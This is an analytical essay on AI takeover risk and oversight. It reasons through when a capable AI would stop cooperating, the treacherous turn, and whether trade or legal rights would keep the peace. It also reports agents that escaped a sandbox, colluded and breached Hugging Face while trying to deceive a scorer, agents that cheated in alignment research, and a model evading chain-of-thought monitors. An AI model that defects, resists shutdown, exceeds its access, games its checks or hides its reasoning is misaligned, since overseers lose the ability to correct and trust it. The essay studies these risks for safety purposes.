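Suppose an agent gains 60 from cooperating with people, 100 from acting alone and succeeding, and 0 from acting alone and failing. If its chance of success is 50%, acting alone is worth 50 on average, so it cooperates. If its chance rises to 70%, acting alone is worth 70, so it stops cooperating. Its goal is the same in both cases. In general, the agent cooperates until its chance of success passes

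(C − F) / (S − F)

where C is the value of cooperating, S the value of succeeding alone and F the value of failing. Here the threshold is 60%. People could raise it to 80% by making cooperation worth 80, or by making failure cost the agent 100. But if the agent's chance of success keeps rising towards 100%, it will eventually pass any threshold below that. People are safe from an arbitrarily capable agent only if cooperation is worth at least as much to it as success.

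In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for what could happen when an agent passes the threshold. While a system with incompatible goals is weak, it has a reason to behave well, because developers would retrain it or switch it off if it didn't. It might behave better as it became more intelligent, since it would understand better what they wanted to see. Once it was strong enough to succeed, it would no longer have that reason. The complaints system in the earlier example behaved well because it didn't know how to alter the database, whereas a system planning a treacherous turn would know what it could do and wait until it was likely to work.

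This limits what developers can learn from good behaviour. Suppose they think a system is equally likely to have compatible or incompatible goals, and they give it 20 independent tests in which it could misbehave. With compatible goals, it would pass them all. With incompatible goals, it would try to pass them all, but in each test it would have a 10% chance of misjudging the situation and misbehaving. It would get a perfect record only 12% of the time, so a perfect record should raise the developers' confidence that its goals are compatible from 50% to 89%. If a more capable system had only a 1% chance of making this mistake in each test, it would get a perfect record 82% of the time even with incompatible goals. The same record should then raise their confidence to only 55%.

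A clumsy system's good behaviour can be quite good evidence about its goals. It is weaker evidence about the goals of a later, more capable version, because the training in between can change those goals, and the clumsy system may never have considered acting alone.

### Is power useful for almost any goal?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examines Bostrom's claim by imagining Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), he treats these desires as if they had been picked at random and asks which choices Sia would be likely to make. If Sia has to choose once between three outcomes, each is equally likely to be the one it wants most, even if one would give it more resources. But Gallow also finds that Sia would be more likely to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and keep more options open. He thinks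 this gives at best weak support to Bostrom's conclusion that superintelligence is likely to lead to catastrophe.

Keeping options open can still matter a great deal. Suppose one door leads to a single room and another leads to a corridor with nine rooms. If an agent is equally likely to prefer any of the ten rooms, there is a 90% chance that its favourite is behind the second door. An agent that lets people switch it off is doing something like choosing the first door, because it leaves itself fewer options.

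Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) reply in *Misalignment or misuse?* that Gallow mostly considers single decisions, while dangerous behaviour would probably involve a series of them. They add that his brief discussion of such series doesn't contradict instrumental convergence. This is a good reply on whether an agent would have reason to stay switched on. It is less convincing on whether the agent would have reason to take over the world, because an agent can keep its own options open without taking away everyone else's, unless the two conflict.

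David Thorstad, another philosopher, argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that the leading mathematical versions of the thesis don't justify the conclusion that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity. Part of the difficulty, as with the orthogonality thesis, is that a result about most possible goals doesn't necessarily apply to the goals that training produces.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also discuss the philosopher Nate Sharadin's objection that a moderate amount of power may serve a goal as well as an extreme amount. A system that runs a bakery could benefit from a second oven, but would gain little from controlling every flour mill in the world. Seizing the mills would also take effort and resources that the system might put to better use learning to bake.

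They give three replies:

- Seizing power might be cheap for a system that was far more capable than everyone else.
- Developers have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals, for which there is always a use for more resources.
- A system that can do many things at once could improve its baking and seek power too.

The first reply is about systems that are better than people in virtually all cognitive capacities, which is what Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mean by AGI. It is much weaker for a system at the level of a typical person.

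Another objection is that an AI system may not pursue any goal consistently. Its behaviour might come from many habits learned in training, each triggered by a different situation. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung respond that a generally intelligent system would still need to be able to plan, and would then notice that power is useful. Even without planning, the system might learn habits of seeking power if they helped it succeed in training. They claim only that the argument for a takeover is credible, and accept that establishing it would require extensive empirical evidence.

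### Goals that are easy to satisfy

A system with a modest goal may gain little from conflict. Suppose one system wants 1,000 paperclips and can get 990 by cooperating. If failure would leave it with none, it should act alone only if its chance of success is above 99%. Another system wants as many paperclips as possible. It can get a million by cooperating and a trillion by taking over the world, so a chance of success above one in a million is enough.

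Limiting what a system wants therefore raises the threshold enormously, but may not be enough to make a very capable system cooperate. The first system would still act alone for the sake of ten paperclips if it were 99.9% sure of success. A system could also have a goal that it can't reach by cooperating. Cooperation is then worth nothing to it, and if failure would leave it no worse off than cooperating, the threshold is zero, however modest the goal.

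### Would trade protect people?

Trade is often worthwhile even for someone who is better at everything. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer is twice as fast, but she would give up $500 of legal work by doing the return herself, so she hires the accountant. The accountant has a comparative advantage, which means giving up less to do the task.

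An AI system might hire people even for work it does better than they do. Salib and Goldstein imagine a system whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It is better than people at maintaining its own servers, but it can't use the same computing power to control repair robots and find primes. It might therefore pay people to do the repairs, perhaps with the formula for a vaccine.

Unlike the lawyer, the system isn't short of time, because it can copy itself. It is more likely to be short of computer chips or energy. If it is short of chips, people make good employees, since they don't need chips to live, but they do need energy. If the system is short of energy and would use less of it than people to do the same repairs, Salib and Goldstein accept that it would have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply for itself and let people starve.

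Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that people can live on what they earn. If $0.50 of computing can do an hour of a person's work equally well, no buyer will pay more than $0.50 for that hour, however large the total gains from trade are. Someone who worked 40 hours a week would earn at most $20 a week.

The economist Noah Smith, whose argument Salib and Goldstein develop, expects computing power to become very valuable because AI systems will have such good uses for it. If its price rose a hundredfold, the maximum wage in the example would rise to $50 an hour. But if better software let a system do the same work with a hundredth of the computing power, the maximum would fall back to $0.50. The maximum therefore rises only if the price of computing power rises faster than the amount needed to do an hour of human work falls. People might also have income from owning chips or land,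 and the limit doesn't apply to tasks that require a human by definition, such as a piano recital by a human.

A more basic problem is that comparative advantage shows that trade is better than no trade, but not that it is better than theft. Suppose human labour is worth $1 billion a year to an AI system, but it could gain $1 trillion a year by taking the land and power stations that people use. Both sides could benefit from trade, but the system would gain more by taking these resources, unless that was risky or expensive. It could also buy the land and power stations, but Salib and Goldstein point out that this gives it a reason to keep the peace only until it owns them.

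### Could legal rights make peace worth keeping?

Salib and Goldstein think the law could help make theft the worse option. At present, an AI system is its developer's property. If its goals differ from the developer's, the developer has a reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the system has a reason to resist. They represent the conflict with these payoffs:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
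|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. But if both attack, they get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 by staying at peace. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise of peace wouldn't solve it, because no court could enforce the promise after one side had destroyed the other. Threatening to punish the AI system for attacking wouldn't help much either, since it already expects people to switch it off.

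Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a legal right not to be switched off would be enough. Such a right benefits the system but leaves people worse off, so the system would have good reason to fear that people would later take the right away.

One proposal is to give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. Courts can enforce small contracts, and both sides gain from each one. If an exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges are worth 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack, and each further exchange adds to the value of peace.

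This calculation gives a gain in the distant future the same weight as a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say that weighting future gains less would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. That is true only if the reduction is small. If each exchange is worth 0.06% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only

3 / 0.0006 = 5,000

With one exchange a day, this is a reduction of about 20% a year. If these payoffs were right, an AI system that saw more than about a 20% chance of people replacing it within the year would do better to attack. Developers currently replace their models much more often than once every five years, so to have reason to cooperate, the system would need larger gains from trade or good reason to expect to stay in use longer.

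Each side also has to trust the other. Even with contract rights, if one side is going to attack, the other does better by attacking too. The payoffs imply how confident each side must be that the other will keep the peace:

| Total value of continued trade to each side | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |

Salib and Goldstein recognise this problem and argue that granting rights would itself help by signalling that people intend to cooperate. They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make the mechanism plausible, but the people studied had roughly equal abilities, so the findings provide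 little evidence about peace across a large capability gap.

### How peace depends on the size of the gap

Salib and Goldstein consider a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side would get 40% of the resources on average, so both should prefer a deal that gives each of them more than that. The AI system might accept a deal that left people with almost 60%.

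The same reasoning gives a much worse deal when one side is stronger. If the AI system wins with probability w and the war destroys a fraction d of the resources, the most that people can keep without making war more attractive to the system is

1 − w(1 − d)

| AI's chance of winning | Resources destroyed | Most that people could keep |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 60% |
| 80% | 20% | 36% |
| 95% | 5% | 10% |
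| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Even a small share might be enough to live well on if AI had made the economy vastly larger. The table leaves out future gains from trade, which would make peace more attractive. But it also applies only if both sides keep to the deal, and a system that expected to be much stronger next year could accept 40% now and take the rest later.

Salib and Goldstein think a system would have to be extremely powerful before it had no reason to cooperate. It would need to defeat people quickly and with few losses, before they could destroy what it wanted. People could make this harder, for example by preparing to cripple advanced chip production in an emergency, which would probably hurt an AI system more than it hurt them. Greater capability might also remove some sources of conflict. A system short of energy could invent a working fusion reactor instead of competing with people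 for electricity.

Rights might also help a system become that powerful. It could use its earnings to buy computing power, improve itself and attack once it no longer needed people. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights, a moderately powerful system would attack anyway, so rights would at worst delay the conflict. They accept that, because of the delay, people could lose a war they might have won earlier. They would therefore forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight, and wouldn't give them rights to reproduce or to keep their activities private.

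Their reply depends on the payoffs in the first table, which make an early attack the best choice. A system with modest goals might have no reason to attack, and in that case giving it wealth could create a new danger without removing an existing one. The case for rights is strongest for a system that people can't reliably control but that still has a lot to lose from a war.

### Many systems instead of one

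Perhaps people wouldn't have to deal with a stronger system alone. If one AI system tried to seize power, others might stop it because they had their own plans for the world's resources. Their resistance might reduce its chance of success from 80% to 40%, which is below the earlier threshold and would make cooperation the better choice again.

*Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025) argues for deliberately keeping a variety of competing systems, on the grounds that the probability of every system turning harmful at once falls exponentially as the number of systems grows. If ten systems each had an independent 10% chance of turning harmful, the chance of all ten doing so would be one in ten billion.

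The calculation assumes that the systems are independent. If all ten were copies of one model with the same flaw, the chance that all of them would turn harmful could be close to 10%. People could also be in danger long before every system turned harmful. With ten independent systems, the chance that at least one turns harmful is about 65%, and people would then be relying on the others to notice and be strong enough to stop it.

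Rival systems don't necessarily protect people either. Two armies can prevent each other from winning and still ruin the farms they fight over. The systems might also agree to divide the world's resources among themselves, especially if people had little to offer. Copies of the same system could reach such an agreement more easily than unrelated systems, because each could predict fairly well what the others would do. Salib and Goldstein warn that if AI systems could easily coordinate with many copies of themselves, legal rights might no longer give them a reason to keep the peace.

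### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI allowed two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their conclusions.

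Each agent was supposed to work alone on exploiting a weakness in a piece of software, but many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. Some found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been using the message board for at least four hours quickly joined in.

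METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the automated scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers. The agents had already found a way to produce the codes that counted as success. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had got the codes, so they were looking for a way to deceive it. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

The incident is good evidence that AI agents can seek power as a means to other goals. Nobody had asked them to break into another company or gain control of OpenAI's internal software store, and they did both because they thought it might help them pass a test. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, has said that they also worked to get better internet access because it might be generally useful. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she gives her personal view that the attack was a major warning. A reader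 commenting on a copy of her post on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests a simpler explanation, that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating and hiding information helped them do so. That explanation is better seen as an example of instrumental convergence than as an alternative to it.

Passing a test is also a very modest goal, but that didn't prevent the attack, because an agent with an impossible task had no honest way to pass. Many agents thought they had already spoiled their chances by seeing a code they shouldn't have seen, so they had little to lose by taking risks.

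The incident is much weaker evidence that AI systems want power for its own sake or would try to take over the world. It doesn't look like a treacherous turn, because the agents described their plans openly in their written reasoning and, in the cases METR saw, those who discussed altering their records were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. The investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, or how training produced their behaviour. OpenAI has said agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May, so some of what they did in July may have been a habit rather than a new plan.

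The agents' cooperation is bad news for anyone who hopes AI systems will keep one another in check. Each agent had its own task, but some ran experiments to get results that might help the others, even though this would probably make them fail their own tasks. According to METR, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their tasks, but joined partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. At least one agent decided the activity was malicious and refused to take part, but the attack went ahead without it.

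## Can people check and correct a system that outperforms them?

The agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face did little to restrain one another, so people need their own ways to restrain them. Oversight means that people judge what a system does and correct it, with or without help from AI. Developers need oversight before anything goes wrong, because they train models by rewarding good work, and someone has to decide which work is good.

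Suppose a developer wants truthful answers to medical questions, but the doctors who judge the answers all share mistaken beliefs about 20% of the questions. A model that always tells the truth is rewarded 80% of the time, while a model that tells the doctors what they believe is rewarded every time. Training will therefore favour the second model, although nobody involved wants that.

When people judge a model's work, the mistakes they share do more harm than random ones, which tend to cancel out. The more information a model has that its judges lack, the more of their shared mistakes it can exploit. The judges' approval is a proxy for good work, and as with any proxy, training harder on it can make the work worse.

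Shah and colleagues at DeepMind wrote in 2025 that supervising a system more capable than its overseer is hard, and gets harder as the capability gap widens, especially at machine scale and speed. For very capable systems, they want AI to help people judge, which they call amplified oversight, and would use the improved judgments in training. In case the training fails, they would also monitor the model and restrict its access, as a company might do with an employee it didn't fully trust.

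### Why judging gets harder

People may be unable to judge the work of a system that outperforms them. In AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, professional commentators at first suspected that its 37th move was a mistake, but it turned out to be excellent. If people had trained AlphaGo by rating each move, they might have taught it not to play that one. AlphaGo could learn from who won the game, but most work doesn't end in a clear win or loss.

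People may also have too much to read. The agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At one minute each, one person would need about 1,167 hours to read them, or 29 working weeks of 40 hours. Thirty-nine people reading without a break would need about 30 hours.

AI reviewers help people a lot with checking a system that outperforms them. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring system by replaying the records of an incident in which AI agents left their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and later breached Hugging Face. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach. The replay was an easier test than a new incident would be,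 because OpenAI already knew what had happened. But in September, when a model in training reached the live internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

Finally, a system may present its work misleadingly. Shah and colleagues give the example of a system whose confident answers stand up to human scrutiny even though it knows they are wrong. More time won't necessarily help the judge, who may spend it studying a false explanation.

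In April 2025, Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions and checked whether the models mentioned the hints in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business press. These figures may overstate the problem. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can influence the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, other measures rated as faithful more than half of the explanations judged unfaithful for omitting a hint.

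### When checking is easier than doing

People can sometimes check work they could never have done. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check in a minute that 83 × 97 is right. For such tasks, a large capability gap doesn't matter much, because the judge only needs to be able to do the check.

Formal proofs are the clearest case of people being able to check a system that outperforms them. Nobody could read the 17 million lines of the Riemann hypothesis proof, but the program that checks them doesn't need to be as clever as the system that wrote them, and the check works even if that system is dishonest. People only have to make sure that the code states the right theorem.

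Software is harder to check. Genewein and colleagues mention a project that used AI to translate a program of about 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks. A reviewer who read ten lines a minute would need about 21 working weeks to read that much code. Running the old and new programs on the same inputs and comparing the results is much quicker, but it can't detect errors that occur only on untested inputs.

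Suppose an AI system recommends a 30-year plan for a country's pensions. Economists can check the arithmetic immediately, but whether the plan works will depend on births, wages and elections over three decades. Even then, nobody will know for certain what would have happened under a different plan. A developer who wants to train a system on such plans can't wait for the results, so judges have to reward plans that seem convincing. The system loses no reward for an error that would take years to show up or that only a better economist would notice.

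Checking work can even be harder than doing it. An honest programmer can easily write a short program, but a reviewer who distrusts the programmer has to rule out every hidden fault. Confirming a fault that someone else has pointed out is easier, so an assistant that looks for faults could help the reviewer a great deal.

### Debate between AI systems

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a human judge decides which has the better case. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that the competition is meant to bring out information that a weaker judge might miss.

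Suppose one system claims that 1,024 receipts add up to £50,000, but the true total is £49,000. The judge has no time to add them up, so a second system asks the first for separate totals for the two halves of the pile. If these add up to £50,000, at least one must be wrong, so the second system picks a wrong one and asks for that half to be divided again. After ten rounds, only one receipt is left, and the judge can see that the amount claimed for it is false. The judge has checked ten additions and one receipt instead of all 1,024.

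*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises a mathematical result that supports this hope. With optimal play, debate can answer any question in the class PSPACE, even if the judge can carry out only fairly quick (polynomial-time) checks. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows moderately with the size of the problem, however long the calculation takes. It probably includes many problems that the judge could never solve alone.

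Optimal play is a strong assumption. In the example, the opponent knows the true total of every half, but in a long argument about pensions, it might know that the conclusion is wrong without being able to find the faulty step. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. The judge can't reject every argument that is too long to follow, because some of them are sound. Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues have worked out conditions under which debate would still be reliable, but someone would have to show that real debates meet them.

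The debaters also have to oppose each other. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) warn that advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge, and that some positions may be easier to argue for whether or not they are true. The persuasion experiments give some reason for concern, because participants largely couldn't tell which of the AI's claims were false. But they didn't have a second system to point out the false claims, as they would in a debate.

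### Can weak models supervise strong ones?

Researchers can't yet test how people would supervise a system that is better than them at almost everything, but they can have a weak model supervise a stronger one. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a weak model on a task, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a strong model on those labels. They then measured

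share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where "student" is the score of the strong model trained on the weak model's labels, and "ceiling" is its score when trained on correct ones. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

The students usually did better than their teachers. With a training method that reinforced the student's own confident answers, GPT-4 nearly matched GPT-3.5 on language tasks, even though its teacher was only about as good as GPT-2. A strong model has already learned a lot about such tasks, so it can work out what is wanted from labels that are partly wrong. But predicting which chatbot answers people prefer is much closer to what developers need from a judge, and on that task ordinary training closed only about a tenth of the gap between the teacher and a student trained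 on correct labels.

These results are now historical, and the analogy was imperfect even in 2023. GPT-4 had learned from text by people who could do the tasks well, but no one has written such text for tasks that no human can do. A strong model may also imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-2's, because its training text contains so many human ones.

Engels and colleagues studied a less cooperative situation, in which the stronger system tries to defeat the oversight. They had language models play four games between an overseer, called the "Guard", and an opponent trying to get past it, called the "Houdini". Each model got an Elo rating for each role, based on its wins and losses. They then compared these ratings with the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, which measure general ability by having people vote for the better of two answers. In most of the games, Guard ratings rose with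 general ability. Houdini ratings rose in some games and stayed flat in others.

Engels and colleagues used these trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the strongest system were 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. In chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent should score about 9% of the available points. The estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check has to succeed, so four checks that each worked 80% of the time would all succeed only 41% of the time. For their estimates, they chose the number of checks that gave the best odds of success.

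| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate has a far higher estimated success rate than the other games, but the debates added almost nothing at this gap, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. The estimated success rates generally fall further as the gap widens. According to *The Oversight Game*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that weak models could judge strong ones in some settings, but not when the gap was too large.

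In the debate results, more capable judges did better on questions that invite common misconceptions, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. This trend is more encouraging because, if it held generally, developers could improve oversight by improving the judge, even if the debaters also improved. On another set of questions, though, neither side's rating changed much with ability.

These percentages are not forecasts for real systems, because the models were acting out roles, and Engels and colleagues measured only single steps and calculated the rest. In the game where models hid faults in code, the faults were often obvious to people. Stronger Houdinis won that game more often mainly because they wrote more working code, not because they hid the faults better. The study gives stronger evidence that the success of oversight depends on the task and the size of the gap than that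 oversight would fail nine times out of ten.

Even a much lower failure rate could be a problem if people had to rely on oversight repeatedly. If each round had an independent 1% chance of an irreversible failure, the chance of getting through 69 rounds without one would be about 50%.

### AI systems that do alignment research

AI systems might also help by finding better ways to train other systems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave this job to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 for ten known problems, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each problem, five agents read the research literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. The agents could see one another's results and had up to 48 hours.

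The agents aimed for a high average across several tests of the same problem. Chen and colleagues used the geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. A method that removed 80% of the problem on one test and none on another would score zero, while one that removed 40% on both would score 40%. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's other abilities.

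The agents made progress on all ten problems. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the problems, Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and the researchers were paid $150 an hour, so developers could afford to have agents try many ideas.

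In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for a method that used only about 2,400 examples, but Claude Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, and the two models were only two points apart on Epoch AI's index of general capability, at 156 and 158.

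All of this relied on tests that distinguished good methods from bad ones. Chen and colleagues cite a warning by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues that automated research can be dangerous where flawed human judgment lets errors through. If nobody has a test for a problem, the agents have no measure to improve against, and people must again judge work they may not understand.

Chen and colleagues also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, and excluded those results. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in some it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a method that broke the rules. The reviewer was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared some of the agents' blind spots. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection and that a system that tried harder might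 do more harm.

### Can people still read a model's reasoning?

Investigators learned a lot about the Hugging Face attack because the agents had written down their plans. Researchers call such written reasoning a chain of thought. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended that developers monitor this text for signs that a system intends to misbehave, but warned that monitoring would miss some cases and might not remain possible.

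For a while, the evidence was reassuring. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models were bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning. This helps an overseer, because such a model can't easily leave out the parts that matter.

Six months later, the company released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely available model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

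OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which people had told the model to evade its monitors. Astra also seemed better behaved overall, receiving about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But fewer flags are weaker evidence of good behaviour when a model is harder to monitor, because the monitors may be missing more.

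Part of the concern is about how developers build models. Several safety experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) were alarmed by reports that Astra used "looped" layers, which let a model do more processing before it writes anything. They feared that other companies would take the design further, until people couldn't read a model's reasoning at all, though they didn't necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

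Later evidence suggests that the problem affects more than one model. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, looked at how well models can reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they do write. Several ordinary ways of improving models increased one of these abilities or the other. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor models were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

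Showing a monitor more of a model's reasoning doesn't always help it catch violations. Exame describes an AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of GPT-6 Astra's actions. The reviewer missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Nobody has explained the difference, and OpenAI didn't say how many records the comparison included. Other researchers have found cases where the reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone didn't. A convincing explanation can mislead an AI reviewer just as it can mislead a person, and two models from the same family may be misled by the same things.

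Developers could penalise a model whenever its reasoning looks bad, but Shah and colleagues advise caution because the model might learn to hide the behaviour rather than stop it. The developers would then still have the problem, without a useful warning sign of it.

### Will success on weaker systems carry over?

Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at DeepMind, thinks developers can work on these problems step by step. His team's 2025 paper assumes that general ability won't jump suddenly as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. If that holds, developers only need a method that will work on the next few generations of systems, rather than on an arbitrarily capable one, and they can test it on each generation before moving on to the next.

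In a December 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Shah said he had seen no compelling argument that AI systems would have catastrophically bad goals by default. Developers were training models on tasks that lasted a week at most, so he expected models to learn to seek short-term rewards rather than long-term power. He also expected safety research to speed up along with the rest of AI research, because the two involve similar work. His median estimate was that monitoring models' reasoning would remain useful for another four or five years.

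Learning from failures has worked well in other fields. Engineers learned to build safe aircraft by investigating crashes and fixing the causes, without a complete theory of what could go wrong. This approach works when faults appear while people can still survive and correct them.

Wiblin objected in the interview that success with current models isn't strong evidence about superhuman ones. Jordan Taylor, who co-wrote the AISI report, makes a similar point in a personal post. He thinks that oversight is fairly good at present and that people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do something bad. But he suspects that we are playing on "easy-mode", because future systems will be better at subverting oversight, understand their own situation better and work more often on tasks that people can't follow.

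In the extreme case, a system planning a treacherous turn would pass every test until it no longer had to. A more ordinary problem is that models often recognise tests. Exame reports an OpenAI study in which six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 84% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 24% of the episodes examined from real use. A model that behaves well in a test it has recognised may not behave the same way in real use.

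Christiano (2026), who helped invent the standard method for training models on human feedback, argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that current training produces models that aim for high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise cheating, he says, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If so, a fall in detected cheating could mean that the fix has worked or that models now cheat in ways the tests miss. He calls the available fixes promising but partial.

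Speed could also undermine a step-by-step approach. Under Shah's assumption, progress could be very fast if AI systems do much of the research, so developers might have little time between generations. Safety tests may not speed up as much as the rest of the work. An agent that trains a model for 30 minutes per attempt can make at most 96 attempts in a row in 48 hours. If a problem appeared only after the model had worked for three days, 96 attempts in a row would take more than nine months. Running them at the same time would be faster, but the agent couldn't use the results of one attempt to improve the next. For this reason, Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may progress more slowly than capability.

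A fault can also be hard to correct once people have found it. Shah told Wiblin that a model such as Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and that a change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly affect the others. When a problem appears after release, developers therefore mostly adjust filters outside the model, which is quicker than changing the model itself. A filter can block a harmful answer, but it doesn't remove the tendency that produced it.

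The evidence from 2026 partly supports each side. OpenAI noticed that its models were becoming harder to monitor because it had been measuring this, as Shah's approach requires, and it found the problem mainly in tests rather than through a disaster. But the reassuring result from March had weakened by September, in a model that people could still examine in detail. Shah's estimate of four or five years may still be right, since monitoring can get worse for a long time before it becomes useless. Developers who rely on monitoring will need an alternative ready before that happens.
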